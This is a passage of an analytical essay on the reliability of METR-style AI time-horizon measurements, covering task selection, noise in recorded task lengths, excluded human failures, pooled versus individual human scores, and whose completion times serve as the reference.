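The choice of tasks matters even more. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 tasks in the original set took people one to four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks, but its horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the few two-to-four-hour tasks. Many of those longer tasks were cybersecurity exercises, and the critique suggests that Anthropic may have avoided training the model on such material for safety reasons.

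Opus 4.6's horizon is just as sensitive to a few tasks. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, and without them the horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from the model's excellent results on RE-Bench, so five tasks out of some 230 account for several hours of its horizon. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 may just be very good at making programs run faster, which RE-Bench often requires.

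### Shorter horizons on real research work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for coding agents on research tasks inside the company, grouped by how long the tasks would take a person. From March to October, the agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

METR's formula converts these figures into rough horizons. If we represent each range by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale, the 50% horizon was about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The October figure is well below METR's figure for Opus 4.6, a model from February. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the October curve is flatter. Each curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% values lie far outside the range of the data.

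Still, this agrees with *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, in which Naam finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. On the rough calculation here, the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, which is not slow, so disagreements about the speed of progress can come from the choice of success rate.

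The kind of work affected the agents' success rate more than its length did. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Doubling the length of a task lowered their success rate by 11 percentage points. Naam thinks benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to mark them, which would explain much of the gap between METR's horizons and OpenAI's.

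### How errors in task lengths affect the result

The formula treats each task's length as known exactly. To estimate the error in these lengths, METR compared the times of different people who completed the same task. It estimates that 80% of single baselines fall within a factor of about three of the true length, so a task recorded at two hours might easily take a typical baseliner 40 minutes or six hours. Averaging four successful baselines reduces the factor to about 1.6. For tasks with only a researcher's estimate, METR compared estimates with times that people later recorded, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four.

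Errors in recorded completion times don't cancel out at the long end of the scale, even when they go in both directions. Suppose many tasks really take eight hours, but the records put some at three hours and others at 24. The longest tasks on the list will then mostly be eight-hour tasks whose recorded times are too high. A model that solves half of them will appear to have a 24-hour horizon when it really has an eight-hour one.

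As a simple check, METR counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight hours long. This lowered the horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. Some horizons stayed above eight hours, so a few tasks with greatly overestimated lengths can't fully explain the high values.

METR also used SIMEX ("simulate and extrapolate"), which adds more error to the task lengths because the existing error can't be removed. METR multiplied the lengths by random factors about as large as the errors it had estimated, repeated this 200 times for each amount of added noise, and recalculated the horizons each time. It then extrapolated the relationship between noise and horizon back to the point where there would be no error in the task lengths.

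Adding as much noise as the data already contain raises the fitted horizon for Opus 4.6 by about 57%. Removing the same amount means dividing the horizon by 1.57, which gives 7 hours and 38 minutes, 36% less than the original figure. But the individual simulations varied widely. The extra noise made no difference in some and more than doubled the horizon in others.

METR concludes that correcting for noise might reduce the 50% horizons of the best models by around 30%, but it can't rule out a reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. A reported horizon of 12 hours would become about eight and a half, with a plausible range from five to 12. The 80% horizons should perhaps go up by 20%, since noise tends to lower them. The effect on the 50% horizon was small for models before Opus 4.5, so random errors can inflate the latest values and still leave the trend since 2019 almost unchanged.

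SIMEX also assumes that the errors are random, so it can't detect a consistent bias, such as long tasks going to unusually fast baseliners. And it doesn't account for METR's practice of computing task lengths only from people who succeeded.

### Estimating human time without timing people

Because long baselines are expensive, some researchers have tried to infer human times from the performance of AI models. In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) fit an ordinary IRT model to the successes and failures of many AI models on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. This gives every task a difficulty without using any human data. METR's tasks also have human times, which the researchers use to fit a line relating difficulty to the logarithm of time.

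The line fits well, with an R² of 0.81. Each additional unit of difficulty multiplies human time by about 2.26, so a task two units harder than a one-hour task should take a person about five hours. Liu and colleagues then use the line to predict times for tasks on the other benchmarks.

They could check these predictions on two benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, the predicted times rose with the annotators' time categories. On Cybench, a collection of challenges from hacking competitions, 92.3% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded time to the first solution. The R² on Cybench was only 0.45, so the method is better at estimating roughly how long a challenge takes than at explaining why some take longer than others.

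The Cybench test also left out every challenge that no model had solved, because IRT can't reliably estimate the difficulty of a task that every model fails. This limits BRIDGE on the longest and hardest tasks, which most need a human completion time, since some of them may not have been solved by any model.

Liu and colleagues' finding that model horizons double about every six months is only partly independent of METR's result, though they describe it as an independent reproduction. They estimate the growth in ability from models' results, including results on benchmarks that METR didn't use, but they convert ability to hours using METR's task lengths. If the longest of those tasks were assigned even longer times, BRIDGE's horizons would lengthen too. Part of the theoretical case for the straight line also relies on METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially.

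The circularity is worse if someone uses the predicted times to compare people with AI. Suppose a visual task takes a person one minute, but models fail it as often as they fail one-hour software tasks. BRIDGE would predict that people need an hour for it, because the method assumes that tasks that are hard for models are slow for people. The comparison would then hide the models' weakness at visual tasks unless someone timed people doing them.

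Asking a language model to read the task and estimate the time avoids this assumption. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 put the Cybench challenges in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated how long they took. On SWE-bench Verified, their estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer tasks from one another.

WeirdML, a benchmark of 17 unusual machine learning problems, relies entirely on such estimates. Its creator couldn't afford to time people, so he asked four language models how long a typical AI researcher would need to reach various scores. Their answers sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. He had also guessed the times himself for three of the problems, and his guesses were about a third as long as the models' estimates for the lowest score and about an eighth as long for the highest.

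With language models' estimates of human completion times, the best AI models' horizons on WeirdML grew from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months. With times adjusted to the guesses of WeirdML's creator, the horizons were three to eight times shorter and doubled every 5.7 months. Overestimating every completion time by the same factor would lengthen every horizon by that factor but leave the doubling time correct. Here the overestimate seems to grow with the difficulty of the target, which makes progress look faster than it was.

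WeirdML also tests whether human completion time matches difficulty for AI. If it did, GPT-5 would have about the same horizon whether calculated from the low target scores or the high ones, but the high scores gave a shorter horizon. A high score on one problem may need a clever idea but little code, while a modest score on another needs a lot of routine code. A person might take equally long over both, but a model has a large advantage on the routine code. Without measured human times, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference between the horizons comes from bad estimates of those times.

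### Counting actions instead of hours

Human effort can also be measured in actions instead of time. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses the number of actions people take. A system that finishes a game in 200 actions when people need 50 has solved it, but much less efficiently.

Actions can be counted in the same way for people and machines. METR's hours measure only how long people take, and an AI agent may finish a "two-hour" task in minutes. An action count is also unaffected by slow reading and coffee breaks. But it ignores time spent thinking, so a player who studies the screen for ten minutes before making the right move gets the same count as one who makes it at once.

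Counting actions also works best when everyone has the same small set of moves, but in programming an action could be a keystroke or an entire file. METR notes that AI agents often write in one step what people write in many, so an action count would make the agents look efficient even when their code was no better.

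## What if different people succeed on different tasks?

METR computes a task's length from the times of the people who finished it, and those people may differ from task to task. Suppose programmer A finishes task X in an hour but fails task Y, while programmer B finishes Y in an hour but fails X. METR would list both as one-hour tasks, although each programmer can do only one of them.

An AI model that solves X and fails Y does exactly as well as A. It succeeds at half of the one-hour tasks, so its time horizon is one hour. Most readers would assume that a competent programmer can finish a one-hour task in an hour. The model would then seem half as reliable as a competent programmer, even though it has matched one.

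This problem gets worse with more specialisms. Suppose there are ten tasks and ten specialists, and each specialist can do only the task in their own field and needs an hour for it. Every task then has a length of one hour, but each specialist would fail nine of the ten. A model that solved five would have a one-hour horizon, but it would solve more tasks than any of the specialists. The scale compares the model with an expert in all ten fields, although the group includes no such person.

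A high success rate among the baseliners doesn't rule this out. If each specialist tried only the task in their own field, nobody would fail and every task length would stay the same. METR tries to match people with tasks in this way. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, mentions success by different engineers on different tasks as one reason METR's figures may make large language models (LLMs) look worse than they are.

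This matters less to an employer who can hire the right specialist for each job. The employer wants to know how long that specialist would take, and the times of people who succeeded are a reasonable estimate. But to say that a model is as good as a software engineer, we would have to know how one engineer does on all the tasks, and we can't get that from METR's task lengths.

### Why long tasks may come out too short

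The people who finish a hard task tend to be the strongest of those who tried it. Suppose that three people in a group of ten finish an easy task in 20 minutes each, and the other seven in 80 minutes. A hard task would take each person nine times as long, so the fast three finish in three hours, while the others would need 12 hours but give up after eight. If a task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who finish, the easy task is 53 minutes long and the hard task three hours. The hard task is therefore rated only 3.4 times as long as the easy one, although it would take each person nine times as long.

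Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures shortens the recorded task lengths, especially on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded. The recorded length of such a task describes only that minority. If the longest tasks take longer than METR recorded, recent models have longer time horizons than METR reports, and progress has been faster.

People succeeded in roughly 62% of their attempts on HCAST. Kwa and colleagues also give a figure of 51%, but that includes attempts on RE-Bench, where people had no target to reach and so couldn't succeed in the same sense. The 62% may be too low, because some of the remaining attempts were set aside for problems such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

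Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of the task lengths for two reasons. Using them properly would have required knowing how the chance of success on each task rises with the time people spend on it, and that takes far more attempts per task than METR could collect. They also wanted to exclude failures whose causes don't apply to AI models. Some people lacked the expertise for their task, and others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were interrupted or got bored. METR's bonuses also gave people a reason to quit.

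This second reason is more convincing for boredom than for a lack of expertise. Models can lack expertise too, and when one fails a task for that reason, METR counts the failure. Kwa and colleagues say that the bias is worst when people fail for reasons that also affect models, such as on tasks that require guessing. A task might have two plausible approaches, only one of which works. If half of the baseliners happen to choose the right one and finish in an hour, METR records a one-hour task. A model that also chooses correctly half of the time is as good as the people, but its 50% success rate looks like a shortcoming because the recorded time leaves out the people who guessed wrong.

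Other errors push in the opposite direction. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that random errors probably make most of the longest recorded lengths too high. And where nobody succeeded, a researcher estimates the length, so unusually fast finishers don't distort it directly. They can still affect it indirectly, since researchers base some estimates on similar tasks that people did finish. It isn't clear which error is larger, so one can't simply add some percentage to the long tasks to correct for the missing failures.

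### What an unfinished attempt tells us

Survival analysis is a branch of statistics for durations whose end nobody has observed. If a patient is still alive when a ten-year study closes, the researchers know only that the patient survived more than ten years. They would underestimate survival badly if they averaged only the survival times of patients who had died. Similarly, if someone stops work on a task after eight hours, we know only that the task would take this person more than eight hours.

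Suppose two people finish a task, one in two hours and the other in four, and a third stops at eight hours without finishing. If we count only the successes, we estimate the task's length as 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of two and four. If we also count the third person as having finished at exactly eight hours, the estimate rises to four hours. This is a lower bound if the third person would have finished later, because a later time would raise the mean.

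To go beyond the floor, we need an assumption about how much people's times vary. If 80% of individual times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, as METR estimates, the length that makes all three observations most probable is about 4.7 hours, two thirds longer than the estimate from successes alone. The calculation treats the third person as needing roughly 12.7 hours, the typical time under this assumption for people still working after eight hours. In a note for METR, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors confirms that survival analysis would raise METR's estimates of task length, but doesn't say by how much.

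The method depends on why people stop. Suppose the third person leaves after 15 minutes because another task pays better. Counting this as a 15-minute finish would lower the task's estimated length from about 2.8 hours, based on the successes alone, to 1.3 hours. Survival analysis avoids that mistake by treating the attempt as evidence only that the person needed more than 15 minutes. This adds almost nothing to the information from the other two times, so the estimate stays at about 2.8 hours.

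But people who leave for better pay have probably judged that this task would take them a long time. Survival analysis normally assumes that those who stop at a given point are no slower than those who carry on, so if the slowest people leave first, the estimate is still too short. If someone stops after eight hours because they are in the wrong field, their attempt can make the estimate too long, since a qualified person might do the task in three hours. METR's baseliners seem to have stopped for all of these reasons, and many gave up without saying why, so a statistician couldn't easily tell the cases apart.

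METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applies a simpler correction to other organisations' benchmarks. It defines a task's length as the expected total human time spent if people try the task one after another until somebody succeeds. In the example above, three people worked for 14 hours in all and produced two solutions, so the length is seven hours. The figure is sensible for an employer who can't tell in advance who will succeed and has to pay for failed attempts too. But it is a poor estimate of how long one person would take, and nobody in the example finished a task in seven hours.

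METR applied this correction to OSWorld, a test of operating ordinary computer programs, where people succeeded 72% of the time. It divided the recorded times by that rate, which lengthened every task by 38%. METR also applied the correction to a mock version of AIME, an American school mathematics contest, where it estimated that a strong contestant would have a 98% chance of solving the first question but only a 10% chance of solving the last. If a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, the correction barely changes the time for the first question and multiplies the time for the last by ten.

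METR didn't correct its own software tasks in this way, again because so many people had failed for reasons that don't apply to models. It concedes that this may make its software horizons too short compared with those in other fields. Horizons for visual computer use are much shorter than for software even though the correction lengthens the OSWorld tasks. Without it, the gap would be even wider.

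### The score of one person and the score of a crowd

The same choice arises on untimed tests. A human score can be the share of tasks that an average person solves, or the share that at least one person in a group solves. The two can differ widely. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, the average test-taker solved 60% of the tasks, but each task was solved by at least two people.

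A benchmark can be fully "solvable by humans" even if a typical person fails four tasks in ten. If ten people try a task and each has a 60% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 99.8% of the time. A model that scores 80% on such a benchmark beats the average person but falls short of the group's 100%.

We also can't tell from the two figures whether different people succeed on different tasks. The figures would fit a group in which six people in ten solve every task and the other four solve none, but also one in which everyone has an independent 60% chance on each task. We could infer from one success that a person in the first group can do all the other tasks, but we could infer nothing about the other results of a person in the second. We would need each person's result on each task to know which group we had.

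The human scores that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab collected for ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the benchmark, show the same pattern. Crowd workers got 77%, while a panel got 98%. The panel got credit for a task if at least two participants solved one or more parts of it within their first two attempts, even if nobody solved all its parts. The Policy Lab sensibly lists such results under "committees", separately from individual scores.

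Some benchmarks use a majority vote, which is a milder form of pooling. The human score of 95.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, comes from the votes of five crowd workers. If five people each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right only 68% of the time. A vote also gives an answer that someone could use in practice, whereas counting any correct answer in the group requires somebody with the answer key to pick it out.

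The human score of 35% on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, is also pooled across the teams that took part. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes the contest behind the score, in which eight teams of four or five people worked on 23 problems at MIT. Most teams solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%. The AI model o4-mini, which was among the best on FrontierMath at the time, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than all the teams combined.

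The teams mostly succeeded on the same problems, so their combined score was low for eight teams. If each team had an independent 19% chance on every problem, together they would have been expected to solve 81% of the problems, but they solved 35%. That was eight problems, while the average team solved between four and five. On average, then, more than half of the teams solved each of those eight problems, and no team solved any of the other 15. All five problems that o4-mini solved were among those eight.

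Epoch AI thinks the average understates what people can do. Sixteen of the problems came from four advanced fields, and no team had an expert in all four. A team without a topologist may fail a topology problem that a team with one would solve. But the combined score is too generous, because it gives people eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. Epoch AI therefore puts human performance in the contest at 20% to 30%. METR has the same difficulty interpreting its failed baselines, because some failures are due to who attempted the task and others to how hard it is.

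Epoch AI also tried to estimate how the teams would have done on the whole benchmark, since research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but only 40% of FrontierMath. Reweighting the results raises the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. However, the same reweighting predicts 37% for o4-mini, almost twice the 19% it scored on the full benchmark, so the estimates for the teams aren't reliable either.

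We can pool a model's attempts as well, and a comparison between people and AI should pool both sides or neither. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems in each of two runs, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Together the runs solved eight different problems, which raises the score from 13% to 17%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined every run of every model it had at the time and found that 57% of the benchmark's problems had been solved in at least one run. That figure corresponds to the human 35%, though the contest used different and on the whole harder problems.

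METR's tasks also have a pooled human score of 100%, because METR included only tasks that at least one person had completed. The average baseliner scored far lower, and Kwa and colleagues worked out what that score would correspond to on their own scale.

### The time horizon of METR's baseliners

They fitted the usual curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as if the baseliners were an AI model. The human time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes 50%. They reasoned that someone who has eight hours for a task should have a horizon of about eight hours. METR paid people for up to eight hours per task, but the human time horizon came out at only about one and a half hours.

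Kwa and colleagues think this figure is artificially low and mainly blame the payment scheme. Reviewers of the recordings also saw people abandon tasks that seemed well within their abilities. Kwa and colleagues therefore warn against comparing the figure directly with models' horizons. Anyone who did so would conclude that o3, with its 110-minute horizon, had overtaken skilled professionals in 2025.

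The payment scheme is probably not the whole explanation, because leaving failures out of the task lengths also lowers the human horizon. Suppose half of all baseliners would finish a task within eight hours, and everyone works hard until the eight hours are up. The success rate is 50%, so this task marks the human horizon. But METR would compute its length from the successful half alone, and with the spread in people's times that METR estimates, the geometric mean for that half is about 4.3 hours. Perfectly motivated people with an eight-hour limit would therefore have a horizon of 4.3 hours on this scale, and the remaining drop to 1.5 hours would be due to early quitting, poor matching and similar causes.

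### Comparing models with people at each length

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* counts these human failures as real failures and proposes a different kind of horizon. METR reports the task length at which a model succeeds 50% or 80% of the time, regardless of how often people succeed at that length. In METR's own data, the human success rate falls to about 22% for 16-hour tasks, and extrapolating the curve gives about 3% for month-long tasks. The post argues that it makes little sense to require 50% success on such tasks before calling an AI system human-level. It suggests using the longest task length at which the model is still more reliable than the baseliners.

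This is the length at which the model's curve crosses the human one. Let h be the model's 50% horizon and b its slope, and let H and B be the same quantities for people. Both curves have the form from the previous section, so they give the same chance of success when

b(ln h − ln t) = B(ln H − ln t)

Solving for t gives

t = H × (h/H)^(b/(b − B))

The post uses a horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58 for GPT-5, and 98 minutes and 0.39 for people. (It measures slopes per doubling of task length, but only their ratio matters here.) The model's horizon is 1.4 times the human one, and the exponent is 0.58/(0.58 − 0.39), or about 3. Raising 1.4 to that power and multiplying by 98 minutes puts the crossing point at about four and a half hours. At one hour, the curves predict success rates of about 66% for GPT-5 and 56% for people. At eight hours, they predict 26% for GPT-5 and 28% for people,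 whose curve falls more slowly.

The exponent has b − B in the denominator, so it becomes very large when the two slopes are nearly equal. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 289 minutes, about three times the human one, and a slope of 0.40. The post rounds the human slope to 0.38 in this comparison, which makes the exponent 20, and three to the twentieth power is about 3.5 billion. With the unrounded values, the crossing point is 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years.

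At that length both curves predict a success rate of a few in a million, so the crossing point has no practical meaning. It is also extremely sensitive to rounding. Elsewhere the post gives the human slope as 0.39, which would double the exponent to 40 and make the crossing point billions of times longer. We can still conclude that Opus 4.5's curve lies above the curve for METR's baseliners at every length in METR's task suite and beyond.

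The post then supposes that the baseliners had been better motivated, raising their success rate on 16-hour tasks from 22% to 50% and leaving it at about 93% on one-minute tasks. The human horizon is now 16 hours, and the human slope drops to about 0.26. Opus 4.5's horizon is less than a third of the human one, and its curve crosses the human curve at 35.9 minutes. People are more reliable on tasks longer than that. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose crossing point of 440 minutes had been far behind Opus 4.5's, is now slightly ahead at 39.4 minutes. Changing one assumption about how hard the baseliners tried moves Opus 4.5's crossing point from geological timescales to under an hour and reverses the order of the two models.

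The post's author agrees that nobody should read much into the 444 billion figure and sees the episode as an argument for better human baselines. The author still thinks it is better to compare models with imperfect human data than to use a success rate that has no known connection with what people achieve. The author also argues that the date at which models catch up with people depends much less on the baselines than the horizon does. The post's projection puts this date around the middle of 2026 with METR's baselines and at the end of that year with the better-motivated ones.

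That stability comes partly from the curve the author chose. The author assumes that the new horizon grows hyperbolically, so it reaches infinity on a definite date. Such a curve is so steep near the end that a much higher human standard delays the date by only a few months. There is a theoretical case for this shape, since the crossing point does go to infinity when the slopes become equal. But the author admits that the statistical evidence for it depends on which models one includes.

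The proposal doesn't solve the problem of different people succeeding on different tasks either, because, as the post says, it still uses METR's task lengths, which come only from people who succeeded. The human slope has a related weakness, because the human curve is an average over many people. Suppose one person has a horizon of 30 minutes, another has a horizon of eight hours, and both have the same steep curve, with a slope of 1.5 in METR's formula. Their average success rate is 50% on two-hour tasks and about 26% on eight-hour tasks. A single person with a two-hour horizon and the same slope would succeed on only 11% of the eight-hour tasks.

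Averaging the success curves of a weak and a strong person can produce a curve that falls more slowly with task length than either person's own. The baseliners' advantage over GPT-5 on long tasks may therefore come from a few very capable people rather than a general human talent for such tasks. To find out, METR would need each person to attempt many tasks of different lengths, so that it could fit a separate curve to each person's results.

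A fixed success rate doesn't require a human success rate. Kwa and colleagues distrust the one they measured, and a model's 50% horizon depends on human data only for the task lengths. The 50% level is also the easiest to measure. According to METR's note, measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. METR adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, and it expects the same at higher levels. These are good reasons to use the 50% horizon to measure progress over time. However, it doesn't show whether a person would have done better than the model on the same tasks, and with METR's human data, the human-relative horizon can't show this reliably either.

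## Whose completion time should count?

METR's contractors know their field, but they have usually never seen the code in a task before. Kwa and colleagues ran a small experiment to measure how much faster someone who knows the code would be. They took five recent issues (requests to fix or improve something in a program) from one of METR's internal code repositories. The METR staff who maintain this code had to resolve the issues anyway, so the researchers recorded how long that took. Contractors and three AI models attempted the same issues, and maintainers marked the solutions as they would review a colleague's work.

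Three of the jobs took a maintainer 5 minutes each and took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. Another took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractors were therefore 5 to 18 times slower. (One issue contained two unrelated jobs, which makes six in all, but the other two have no contractor times.)

If the same ratios held for METR's tasks, a two-hour time horizon would correspond to 7 to 24 minutes of a maintainer's time. A manager who assumed the two hours referred to the people who wrote the company's software would overestimate how long a task the model can complete by a factor of at least five.

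### Which time predicts AI success?

Kwa and colleagues found that the models did about as well as predicted from contractors' completion times, but worse than predicted from maintainers' times. We can check this with METR's formula, using the three models' horizons on METR's own tasks. We assume a slope of 0.8, which is typical of real models. The table covers only the four jobs with both contractor and maintainer times.

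| Model | Time horizon | Predicted from maintainer time | Predicted from contractor time | Average mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 55% | 14% | 9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New) | 29 minutes | 75% | 29% | 36% |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 79% | 35% | 43% |

The marks run from 0 to 1 and give partial credit, so they aren't quite success rates. Still, contractor time is much closer for all three models.

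Neither kind of time explains which jobs the models could do. o1 averaged over 0.8 on two of the three five-minute jobs and zero on the third, which only required simple comments in ten files. None of the three models managed that job in about 30 attempts.

### Knowing the trade and knowing the code

Maintainers might be faster because they are better programmers or because they already know the program. Kwa and colleagues call the second advantage "context", meaning information that experienced employees use but that the task description leaves out and most outside experts lack. For example, the 20-minute issue contains only a short title and one sentence saying that METR's resampling method doesn't reweight the runs. A maintainer knows which file that refers to and why it matters.

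But the contractors also lacked some general knowledge. They had to find out what DVC was (a tool for tracking versions of data), or remind themselves what bootstrapping meant. An outside expert who used both every week would have been faster, even without having seen METR's code. The AI models, by contrast, knew the tools and techniques but had trouble with the wider context of a real codebase.

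The experiment can't separate the two advantages because the maintainers had both. Separating them would require people who know the tools but not the code, or METR's maintainers working on somebody else's program.

The experiment is also very small, with one contractor's time on each of four jobs, one of them on a slightly different version. Even the smallest ratio was above five, which is good evidence that insiders can be many times faster on short jobs in their own code, though the exact ratio remains very uncertain. METR's main tasks are meant to need little context, so nobody has a maintainer's advantage on most of them, and the conversion factor for them is probably smaller.

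### Speed as a constant factor

The simplest way to describe differences in speed is to give each person a single factor. Someone who takes twice as long as a colleague on one task would then take about twice as long on every task. Psychometricians have used this idea for computerised tests, where the computer records how long each answer takes. Van der Linden (2006), in *A lognormal model for response times on test items*, writes it with logarithms:

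ln t = β − τ + ε

Here t is the time a person takes on an item, β is the item's time intensity (how much work it involves), τ is the person's speed, and ε is random variation. Subtracting a constant from ln t divides t by a constant factor, so a person whose τ is 0.69 higher than someone else's typically takes half as long, whether the item takes ten seconds or ten minutes. The model fitted data from an American armed services test battery very well, and much better than a model without the logarithm.

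If the model holds, the choice of reference group hardly matters for trends. Suppose maintainers are 12 times faster than contractors on every task. Measured in maintainer time, every task length and every AI model's horizon is then a twelfth as long, and the predictions of METR's formula don't change. A horizon that grew from one hour to two in contractor time grew from 5 minutes to 10 in maintainer time, so it doubled in the same number of days on either measure.

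The choice of whose time to count does change the date at which models reach a given horizon. At METR's January estimate of one doubling every 131 days, a fivefold difference in horizon amounts to about ten months of progress, and an 18-fold difference to about a year and a half. Kwa and colleagues worry more about the doubling time because, by their calculation from o1's horizon, halving every horizon would delay a one-month horizon by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by 4.8 years.

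### When the factor changes with the task

On METR's four jobs, the contractors took 64, 76, 88 and 93 minutes longer than the maintainers. This looks more like about 80 extra minutes for getting to know the code than a constant factor. Adding 80 minutes to the maintainers' times predicts 85 minutes for each of the three short jobs and 100 for the longer one. Multiplying their times by 12, roughly the average ratio, predicts 60 and 240 minutes. The contractors took 69 to 93 minutes on the short jobs and 113 on the longer one. However, most of the difference in fit comes from the longer job, and the contractor would have needed more than 113 minutes to finish it properly.

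One of the jobs without a contractor time, which took a maintainer 235 minutes, would have been a much better test. A contractor would need a little over five hours if contractors take a fixed amount of extra time, and about 47 hours if they always take 12 times as long.

For recent models the two assumptions give very different results. If contractors still take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a 12-hour horizon in contractor time is between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours in maintainer time. If they always take 80 minutes longer, it is 10 hours and 40 minutes. A fixed difference also makes progress look faster in maintainer time. When the horizon grows sixfold in contractor time, from two hours to 12, it grows sixteenfold in maintainer time, from 40 minutes to 10 hours and 40 minutes.

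SWE-bench Verified is a second case, and its time estimates assume some familiarity with the software. Kwa and colleagues use 3.9 minutes to represent the shortest category, but METR's contractors averaged 32.9 minutes on four of those problems, about eight times as long. On two problems from the one-to-four-hour category, represented by 120 minutes, the contractors averaged 131.6 minutes, only 10% longer.

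Contractor time rises fourfold between the two categories, while estimated time rises about 31-fold. If the relationship is a power law, estimated time grows as contractor time raised to the power of about 2.5, because 4 to the power of 2.5 is 32. Each doubling of a horizon in contractor time is then about two and a half doublings in estimated time, so the doubling time is shorter by a factor of about 2.5. On METR's own tasks, horizons doubled every 143 days in 2024, so the calculation predicts a doubling time of about 57 days on SWE-bench Verified. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days.

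Six problems are too few to trust the exact power, and the two sets of tasks differ in other ways. But the horizons of individual models changed as expected. Claude 3 Opus, one of the weaker models, had a horizon nearly eight times longer on METR's tasks than on SWE-bench Verified, while o1's horizon was slightly shorter on METR's tasks.

One of the paper's main authors argues in a note for METR that even errors related to task length would barely affect the doubling time. This holds for the long-run trend. If the ratio between two groups' times drifts by a factor of four over the 10,000-fold range of task lengths, the doubling time changes by about 13%. But if the same drift happens between one hour and 16 hours, where most recent progress has occurred, the doubling time in that range changes by a third.

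### Different people, different strengths

A constant factor also fails if one person is faster on some tasks and another is faster on others. *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling* (van der Linden, 2009) gives the times of two students on 15 questions from a college test of quantitative and scientific skills. The second student was slower on 13 of them and took nearly twice as long overall, but the ratio of the second student's time to the first's ranged from 0.7 to 8.3 across the questions. The ratio was highest on questions that the first student answered almost at once, perhaps by guessing. Without the three questions answered fastest, it still ranges from 0.7 to 2.6.

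Some of this variation is chance, because the same person wouldn't take exactly as long on the same question twice. Since each student answered each question only once, we can't tell how much of the variation reflects real strengths and weaknesses. METR has the same problem with its contractors.

Psychometricians have extended the model to deal with this. *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times* describes a version that multiplies the logarithm of a person's speed by a number specific to each item. If that number is 1 for one task and 2 for another, someone who is twice as fast on the first is four times as fast on the second. Becker, Debeer and colleagues found that a model of this kind can fit real test data better than the simple one. If the number rises with task length, changing the reference group changes the doubling time as well as the horizon.

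The other extension, *Variable Speed Across Dimensions of Ability in the Joint Model for Responses*, estimates a separate speed for each person in each area of ability that a test covers. A security specialist and a machine learning specialist could then each be faster in their own field, so no single factor would convert one person's times into the other's.

Finally, some people would never finish some tasks, but the formula for ln t gives everyone a finite time on every task. Someone who doesn't know any topology probably won't prove a theorem in it by working ten times as long, unless they use the time to learn the subject. If they never finish, there is no ratio between their time and an expert's.

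### How much do programmers differ?

The most famous figure for differences between programmers, 28 to 1, comes from *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1968). The study tested whether programmers find errors faster when they work directly at a terminal ("online") or when they hand in each run and wait two hours for the result ("offline"). Twelve programmers with an average of seven years' experience each wrote and debugged two programs, one to evaluate algebraic equations and one to solve a maze. The slowest took 170 hours to debug the algebra program and the fastest took 6.

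*The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading* (Prechelt, 1999) showed that this ratio compares people who worked under different conditions. It pools the online and offline groups, and the recorded hours included time spent waiting for results. Within either group, the slowest person took at most 14 times as long as the fastest. Three of the twelve also wrote in a low-level machine language instead of the recommended one, and two of those three were the slowest. Without them, the largest ratio was 9.5.

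Prechelt's more important objection is to comparing the slowest person with the fastest at all, because the ratio of their times grows with the size of the group. If people vary as much as METR estimates its baseliners do, the slowest person would typically take about 16 times as long as the fastest in a group of 12, and over 70 times as long in a group of 100 from the same population.

Prechelt suggests dividing a group into a slower half and a faster half and comparing the typical person in each. He collected 1,491 work times from 614 people in 61 software experiments or parts of experiments. The typical slow person took about twice as long as the typical fast one, and somewhat longer when the task was to write a program. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes*, a 2022 article, reports that Java programmers in a later set of Prechelt's data took from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17, but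 that the ratio between the two halves was only 2.55. METR's estimate of the variation among its baseliners would give a ratio of about 3.2 between the halves.

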